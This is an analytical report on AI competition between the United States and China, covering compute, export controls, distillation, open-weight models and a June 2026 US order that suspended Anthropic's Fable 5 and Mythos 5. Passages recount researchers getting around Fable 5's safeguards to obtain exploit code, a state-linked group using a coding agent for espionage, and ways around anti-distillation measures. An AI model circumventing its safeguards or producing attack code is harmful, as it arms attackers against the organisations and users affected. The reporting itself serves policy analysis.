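One frontier training run needs only a small share of a country's compute. The Horinger data centre has 7% of the capacity of the largest one, but if its chips ran at a third of their top speed for 90 days, they would do about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. Huawei's software is immature, so real runs would probably be slower, but even at a sixth of top speed Horinger could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in the same time. A compute shortage therefore limits the number of runs and experiments a country can do more than its ability to do any single run.

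Pooling compute in this way is harder for a country than for a company. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted in 2025 that China's domestic chips were scattered among many developers and often defective. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that China could make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American developer does, and that they compete too fiercely to do so.

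Chinese developers also spend less of their compute on customers, as Z.ai's accounts show. Publishing a model's weights helps because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. But this explains the position of small developers better than that of the country. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs about 430,000 H100e to serve chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, more than three times what it needs for training. Moonshot was looking abroad mainly for chips to serve users, which suggests that developers with little compute first feel the shortage when they attract customers.

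Finally, followers can learn from leaders, partly through distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

### Whether the controls bite later or backfire

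China built up a supply of foreign memory and rented compute before export controls tightened, and much of it is running out. The foreign memory will be gone by the end of 2026, and operators that rent more than a threshold amount of compute to Chinese companies need licences by February 2027. ChinaTalk estimates with a model that each 10% of China's rented compute that the new rule actually stops will delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require Washington to stop roughly half. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Any delay in capability would also be shorter than the delay in compute.

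Meanwhile, frontier clusters keep growing. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. If the size of the world's largest data centre continued to double every seven months, it would be about four and a half times as large by then, and Horinger would fall from 7% of the largest centre's size to a little under 3%. CFR also argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as its demand for compute rises. Anthropic believes that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, but it competes with the Chinese developers the controls would hold back.

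The opposing view is that export controls force Chinese companies to build a chip industry they would otherwise have neglected. Nvidia has lost almost all its Chinese sales, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Heffernan cites a Reuters report that data centres with state funding must use only Chinese chips. Epoch suggests this could help Huawei improve its software, the weakest part of its product. If Chinese developers move their work to Ascend chips, they will expose faults that Huawei can fix, as American developers have done for Nvidia for years. But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

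Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes the backfire argument harder to assess. It could mean that the controls had already convinced Chinese leaders never to depend on American chips again, in which case lifting them came too late. Or it could mean that Beijing wanted a domestic industry anyway, and the controls mainly denied Chinese developers good chips in the meantime. Either way, China faces a trade-off that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes as one between better models now and resilience to sanctions later, because chips and engineers used to make Huawei's systems work are unavailable for training.

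Rising Huawei sales can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028, after the foreign memory has run out, would be much better evidence. Epoch forecasts about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which would mean the shortage is real and growing. If Huawei instead made several million with Chinese memory, the controls would appear to have spurred Chinese industry.

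Training on Chinese chips alone would be another sign. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing*, from Chinese state media, celebrates a domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips, completed in July 2026, but doesn't specify how powerful the chips are. A near-frontier model that outsiders could confirm was trained on such a cluster would be strong evidence of self-sufficiency. Developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which so far is evidence against self-sufficiency.

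The rule on rented chips is the cleanest test, because it cuts one large source of compute at a known date. If licences are refused and Chinese models still trail by four to eight months at the end of 2027, on private tests as hard as the one Kimi K3 failed, compute matters less than the controls' supporters think. If the lag grows, the chip shortage will be the likely cause, unless American developers have also become better at preventing distillation.

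## How a country with less compute can catch up, and how far

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. Like them, other countries short of chips could train more efficiently, train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, or start from an existing open-weight model. So far, no follower has passed the leaders on Epoch's index.

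### Better training methods

Better training methods reach the same capability with less computation. Analysts combine chips and methods in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that doubles its efficiency has twice the effective compute on the same chips.

Estimates of how much efficiency improves each year range from about 3 times to 60 times, mostly because they measure different things. The usual figure of about 3 comes from Epoch AI researchers, who tracked how much compute a model needed to predict text equally well, so it mainly covers the first stage of training. Later stages have also improved quickly. If they add another doubling each year, the combined gain is about 6 times, close to some other estimates.

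The estimated efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year apply only to followers. The estimates compare the compute the first developer needed to reach a benchmark score with the compute a later developer needed to match it. The later developer may have read the first one's papers, bought similar data and trained on its model's outputs, and the estimates count any resulting savings as efficiency gains. The later developer may also have tuned its model to the benchmark, so the highest estimates are probably too high.

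Epoch AI lists three ways to make up for a lack of compute: finding new algorithms and better data before the leaders do, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The first looks the least promising. Epoch's Anson Ho argues, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that developers with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many improvements.

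Chinese developers have still made real improvements. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan pointed to published Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. But anyone can use a published method, and in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

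### Last year's level and today's

Efficiency gains make it cheaper to match an older model. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could reach the same level three years later with one twenty-seventh of the compute. That would cost about $1.5 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Many universities could afford that, but their model would be three years out of date.

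Running a model of a given capability has become cheaper too. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, cited in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so most of the drop must have come from smaller models, better software and price competition. Gomes warns that running a foreign model cheaply does not teach a country how to train one.

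Cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself, because the leader benefits from it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer, including the richest, can build a better model with the compute it already has.

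If the leader has 16 units of compute and the follower has one, a published method that doubles efficiency lets the follower train a model that used to need two units and the leader train one that used to need 32. The leader still has 16 times as much effective compute. It may even gain more than the follower, since Epoch AI notes that some innovations help developers with a lot of compute the most. A follower can narrow the gap only with a method that the leader lacks or has no use for.

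### How long the gap lasts

A gap in compute can be converted into a lag in time. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A follower that is L years behind has as much effective compute today as the leader had L years ago. Since then the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of G^L, which must equal the gap between them:

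G^L = R

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the leader has 16 times as much compute, the compute used for training grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold a year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 15 = 2.77 ÷ 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so it changes slowly as the ratio changes. A follower that doubles its compute relative to the leader's gets only about three months closer. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is about 12 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 20 months behind.

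The result depends more on which estimate of efficiency growth applies. The table keeps the ratio at 16, and its last column shows how long a follower that buys no new chips would need to reach today's frontier.

| Efficiency gain per year | Lag if compute also grows 5× a year | Wait for today's best level with no new chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6× | 10 months | 19 months |
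| 16× | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60× | 6 months | 8 months |

The bottom two rows cover everything a follower can take from the leaders, including their models' outputs. They give a lag of six to eight months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for China. The top row describes a follower that shares the leaders' methods but can't train on their models' outputs.

The top row is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 13-month lead, which is based on the past relationship between compute and capability. The formula also gives 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same 16-fold ratio and an error in it would affect both results. That ratio includes the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

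### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that leader and follower use equally good methods. If the leaders have secret methods that make them twice as efficient, the ratio of effective compute rises to 32 and the lag to 15 months. The lag would be longer still if the leaders used their strongest models to speed up their own research and didn't share the results. Leaders also keep finished models to themselves for a while before releasing them. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured American lead.

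The formula also assumes that compute grows at the same rate on both sides. If the follower's compute grows only 3 times a year while the leader's grows 5 times, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's rises from 16 to 44 in two years, and the lag from 12 months to 17. Slower growth on both sides also lengthens the lag. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If training compute grew no faster than that, a 16-fold gap would mean a lag of 16 months, though the leader would also improve less in each of those months.

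When growth rates differ, "how far behind" can mean either how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which is what the formula calculates, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the follower's compute and efficiency each triple every year, the first answer is 12 months and the second is 15. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* uses a definition closer to the second, the time one country needs to develop the same capabilities as another.

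The estimated lag also depends on which compute ratio is used. The ratio of 16 compares all the compute available to the two groups of developers, but a follower can put an unusually large share of its compute into one training run. On Epoch's speculative estimates, OpenAI used 4.4 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. At that ratio, the lag would be less than seven months without any distillation. The right ratio probably lies between 4.4 and 16, because a good final run also depends on the compute used for earlier experiments. China's short lag may therefore be due partly to concentrating its compute, and less to distillation than the Institute for Progress believes.

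Chips also help a country catch up only if someone uses them to train frontier models. Scaling01 writes that Europe has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing. Mistral's best model in April 2026 was 16 months behind the first American model to reach its level.

### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models into small ones that are cheap to run. The dispute is about companies that collect a competitor's outputs without permission.

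Distillation saves the most compute in reinforcement learning, which has become the most compute-intensive part of training. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from about a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers to a problem and the training rewards the ones that work. If a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, its developer needs 40 million attempts to collect 800,000 correct solutions. A follower could get a similar collection by sending the finished model about 800,000 questions.

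DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a big improvement for little compute, though the small model still got more than half of the test wrong. The experiment gives little evidence of how close a large model could get to the model it learned from.

A follower also needs a strong base model (the result of the first stage of training), which it has to pay for or download. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation shortens the costly last step from a strong base model to a nearly frontier-level one.

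The Institute for Progress estimates a 13-month lag and credits distillation with recovering about half of it. In the formula, halving the lag is equivalent to cutting the compute ratio from 16 to its square root, 4. On this estimate, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute would.

The evidence for this estimate is thin. ChinaTalk reports that the institute based it on a few sources, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Others give similar estimates, including Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the present gap could almost double without distillation. Chan disagrees, arguing that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive report by the American think tank SCSP, points out that benchmark scores can't separate a developer's own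 progress from its gains from distillation. It also treats Anthropic's counts of the messages Chinese firms collected as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

ChinaTalk argues that followers benefit from more than distillation. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Leaders pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning practice tasks, which sellers often offer to more buyers at lower prices some months later. Followers also learn from papers and gossip which research ideas worked, without paying for the ideas that failed.

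### Whether the leaders can stop it

American developers are trying to stop followers from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

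Some ways already exist around the measures AI companies use to stop others from training on their models' outputs. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers that provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary of the reasoning, and models trained on those reconstructions improved a great deal.

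A model's programming ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. When a model writes software through a developer's account, it edits files and runs tests on the developer's own machine, where every step is visible. A follower can collect these steps and run the code to check whether they worked. To prevent this, the leader would have to restrict access to the model, and it would lose customers. Anthropic may be giving up 5–7% of its revenue through its present measures, according to the Hindustan Times. At October's annualized revenue of $81 billion, that is between $4 billion and $6 billion a year.

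Early reports suggest that the restrictions are having some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It also reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases and that DeepSeek is struggling with the limits on distillation. But Washington was restricting rented chips in the same months, and Z.ai's delay reportedly came from a shortage of chips, so these reports can't show how much distillation mattered.

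Anthropic, which would profit from a longer lead, claims that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and distillation stopped. The formula gives a lead of 12 months at today's ratio, but a 24-month lead would require a ratio of 225. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese developers to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which China will have made only about 1.7 million, according to Heffernan. If they had only those chips and their compute fell in proportion, the ratio would be about 43 and the lag 17 months. To get to 24 months, American developers would also need much better methods than Chinese ones or much faster growth in compute.

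### Why copying rarely leads to first place

A follower that depends on distillation can only learn what the leader's model already does. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and that surpassing it this way would be difficult. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, the reason The Information gave.

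The follower's speed also depends on the leader's. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own compute, people and data and a part that comes from the United States. They ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which can't be inferred from today's lag. As a partial answer, ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies kept new models private for six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

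European developers may not be able to use this route. Sequoia argues that Western companies cannot lawfully train on the outputs of American frontier models, and that Chinese companies do so anyway. If that is right, a European developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute should expect to be about 12 months behind, as in the table's top row, unless it starts from someone else's open weights.

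### Starting from open weights

A country with less compute can skip the most compute-intensive parts of training by downloading a trained model with open weights and training it further for its own language, industry or army. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the recent progress comes from further training and from giving models more time to work on an answer. A country can do both with a downloaded model.

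The downloaded model is also better than anything most countries could train. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap between the best open and closed models at 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the lag was three months. A country with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute would need about 12 months to reach by itself a level it can download after four, so open weights save it about eight months.

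Developers with little compute also help one another by releasing open weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits China's open approach with speeding up its laboratories' work. A small developer can build on what a larger one has published and use its own chips for improvements, which it may publish in turn.

The follower still needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and a service with many users needs far more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that K3 is free to download but needs advanced, mostly American chips to run. Many countries have none to rent at home. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with graphics chips, the type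 used for AI, in only 30 countries. Smaller open models run on ordinary servers, but they are less capable.

Open weights are the result of a training run and don't include the knowledge of how to train a model. A developer can publish them without the data, the code or a record of failed experiments. Engineers who only adapt finished models don't learn to keep thousands of chips working together for three months or to notice early when a run is going wrong. Gomes therefore separates the ability to use a model cheaply from the ability to train one and align it with a country's own language and institutions.

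The publisher also chooses when to release a new model, which languages to train it on and whether to publish it at all. American companies such as Meta pioneered open weights, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free. That gives developers whose expenses are many times their revenue a reason to stop publishing their best models.

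Governments could interfere too. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American developers. China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded. A European ministry that built its services on K3 could face American pressure to replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, but consider them more exposed to political pressure than people commonly assume.

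If publishers stopped releasing models, followers would keep the copies they already had, but those copies would soon be outdated. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September on one index of model intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). After about eight months, a country with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute could train a better model than the last one it downloaded, if it still had people who knew how to do a large training run.

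## Government control over access to the strongest models

Users can suddenly lose access to a closed model, unlike one they have downloaded. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide, including Americans. The government had previously applied export controls to AI chips but had never used them to cut off access to a model.

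### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had reason to take such skills seriously. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations.

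On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

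The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the flaws were minor and already known.

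Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, a hostile intelligence service could have obtained elsewhere anything the order withheld, at least in this case. A method that unlocked all of the model's hacking skills would have been far more serious, but Anthropic said nobody had found one.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He also exempted the foreign staff of these partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

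Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

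### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

BIS, the export control agency, can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. For the June letter, Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under BIS regulations, allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

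Lawyers doubted that either power extended as far as the order did, first because of what BIS was controlling. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's parameters, or weights. Weights fit export law fairly well because anyone with enough computers can run a copy. But customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so controlling the weights alone would have affected only the Anthropic employees who handle them.

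It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question. The model runs on a server, and only the answer goes to Paris. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked this power.

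BIS treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model releases the technology behind its answers when it responds to questions, since BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet BIS doesn't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. The analogy is legally reasonable, but it may understate how well distillation works, since developers behind the frontier already use it on a large scale.

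Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer containing working attack code might itself be controlled. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not the whole model unless Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

The order also covered far more people than the military intelligence rule, which concerns a short list of countries. Canadian civilians needed a licence just as Russian officers did. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to restrict every foreign person.

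In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for such a letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The order was no longer in force a week later, so the case was no longer urgent.

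### Where the controls stand after November 2026

When BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November, it deleted the control category for model weights, which Holland & Knight identifies as 4E091. BIS had never enforced the category, so the deletion changed little in practice. The deletion also did not affect the June powers, because Lutnick had not relied on the category.

Companies therefore face no published threshold for when a model needs a licence, but BIS can still send them a letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which partners get it early. It expressly rules out mandatory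 licensing, but Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another letter makes the arrangement compulsory in practice.

The November rule may also make the next letter easier to defend. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an expansion of the authority BIS claims. The claim is narrower than the one in June, because a company that rents chips uses a physical product BIS already controls. But if courts accept it, the government will have a better argument that remote use of a model is covered too.

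BIS could make access more predictable by publishing technical criteria. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category in the control list for newly identified technologies, which would tell every developer in advance what concerns the government. For now, foreign customers also have to guess how politics will affect their access. The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking capabilities.

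### Whether access to models decides who can do research

Eighteen days without Fable 5 did little lasting harm to anyone's research. A permanent refusal of access could matter more if strong models speed up the work of building their successors. The models' owners would then improve their methods faster than everyone else, and the gap would keep widening.

The lag formula gives an idea of how much the gap could widen. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is about 12 months behind if training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace of research, so that its efficiency improves ninefold a year while the follower's still improves threefold. After two years, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 16-fold to 144-fold, and the follower is 22 months behind.

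Lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This measure would not show the effect of the speed-up at first, because for the first year the follower is still reaching levels the leader passed before the speed-up began. In this example, the measured lag stays at 12 months for the first year and is only about 16 months after two years. A stable Chinese lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't accelerating American research.

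The changes at the top of Epoch AI's index are somewhat better evidence. If having the best model gave a developer a large advantage in research, that developer should tend to stay in first place, but the lead keeps changing. This is evidence against a large advantage from having a slightly better model, though we can learn little from it about developers with no strong model.

The most direct evidence would be how much AI speeds up research inside these companies. Outsiders can't observe that, and a company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to report a high figure. Even if AI did a large share of research tasks, that wouldn't prove research was faster, because progress depends on experiments that still need compute.

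Developers can also restrict the use of their strongest models for research. Fable 5 limits how much it will help anyone develop frontier language models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. An outside developer with full legal access therefore gets less research help from Fable 5 than Anthropic's staff could get from an unrestricted version. If AI-driven research widens the lead, developers' decisions about what to share may matter as much as Washington's.

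Open-weight models limit the damage from both, because a developer that lost access to every closed model could still use a downloaded open model to write code and run experiments.

### Whether an American developer could move abroad

A developer that wanted to escape such orders would have to move its money, staff and models to another country and get a supply of chips there. Washington could block most of this. Sending a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even if it doesn't sell them. Shipments to Britain or France don't need a licence today, but the June letter showed that BIS can impose a requirement on one company within hours. BIS could also stop TSMC and other manufacturers from supplying the company's new data centres.

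The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, once he has declared an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Banks and cloud companies that helped a developer move abroad in breach of such an order would be breaking the law too. Neither this power nor export controls need a vote in Congress, but nationalising the developer probably would, so a president can more easily keep it in the country than take it over.

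The company could move its headquarters to London without moving any chips and keep renting American data centres, but the US government could still give orders to the owners of those data centres. Building abroad with new chips would take years, and the company would depend on American export rules throughout.

Moving the model itself might be easier, because its weights are a computer file and BIS has deleted the category that would have controlled them. The emergency powers law also exempts "informational materials", and a company might claim that its weights qualify. Nobody has tested that argument on a frontier model, and a company that tried it would risk criminal penalties.

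The government's approval of sales of powerful chips to China is weak evidence that it would lack the will to stop a frontier developer from leaving, because chip sales bring money to American companies and a departure would take it away. Courts are a more serious check on the government, since they have already ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers. But tariffs are taxes, and the emergency powers law was written for blocking transactions.

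Engineers are the hardest to keep because they can resign and take what they know with them, as former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind did when they founded Mistral. Those who leave start well behind their old employer because they lack its compute and money. Even so, a country that wants an American-style developer is more likely to get one by hiring engineers than by attracting a company.

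### Whether refusal makes others build their own

Satellite navigation is the best-known precedent for allies building their own technology because they were refused access or feared they would be. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately gave civilians a less accurate signal. European governments didn't want their aircraft, ships and armies to depend on a service that Washington could degrade or withhold. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, and opened the first services in December 2016.

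Galileo shows that allies will pay for an expensive duplicate of a system the United States already provides. It is weaker evidence that a duplicate of a frontier model would be useful by the time it was finished, because a model that is fourteen months late has already lost most of its customers to better ones, whereas a navigation system is still useful even if it takes fourteen years to build. The builders of a frontier model would also need chips whose sale Washington controls.

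In other ways, AI is easier than satellite navigation. Europe can start from open-weight models, which had no free equivalent in satellites. A company can also keep a second model ready in case it loses the first, just as most navigation receivers now use several systems at once. A model that only has to keep hospitals and ministries running during a cut-off doesn't need to be the best in the world. The satellite precedent therefore supports building a fallback more strongly than it supports trying to build the best model.

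*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the June order helped China. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download and advertised it as having no borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was coincidence. The advertising was clearly a response to the order, but training a model takes longer than a few days, so these developers must have been building their models before Lutnick wrote his letter.

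They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of usage in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare prices and switch easily. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, so its customers did not leave in large numbers after the shutdown. Governments and large foreign firms may take longer to respond because they sign multiyear contracts.

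Foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading American developers, so Graylin and Rosenwasser also conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. That overstates the effect, because the order did not apply to foreign-born people who are citizens or lawful permanent residents. Still, a developer that suddenly lost even a smaller share of its researchers would have trouble fixing the flaw that worried the government.

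CEPA adds that the shutdown hurt network defenders, since they lost the same tools as the attackers. Attackers who already used Chinese open-weight models lost nothing. Foreign defenders who switched to GLM-5.2 would have had a weaker tool, but one that no government could turn off.

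## States outside Europe that are trying to build their own models

The June order gave governments a new reason to want models of their own, but many had started earlier. CNAS keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, which are government-backed efforts to hold AI chips, models or data under national control. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Those countries produce 90% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China, but few of them are trying to reach the frontier.

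### What governments are paying for

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project if a government has documented its commitment, contributed money or something else of value, and treats domestic AI as a strategic asset. The financial threshold is low. According to the index's methodology memo, it is $2 million of public money for infrastructure, enough to buy 66 H100s at $30,000 each, and $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States and China, ordinary purchases of access to commercial models, and partnership announcements without concrete commitments.

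About 59% of the projects are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. By comparison, Anthropic spent about $6 billion in half a year on compute for training, research and internal use. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

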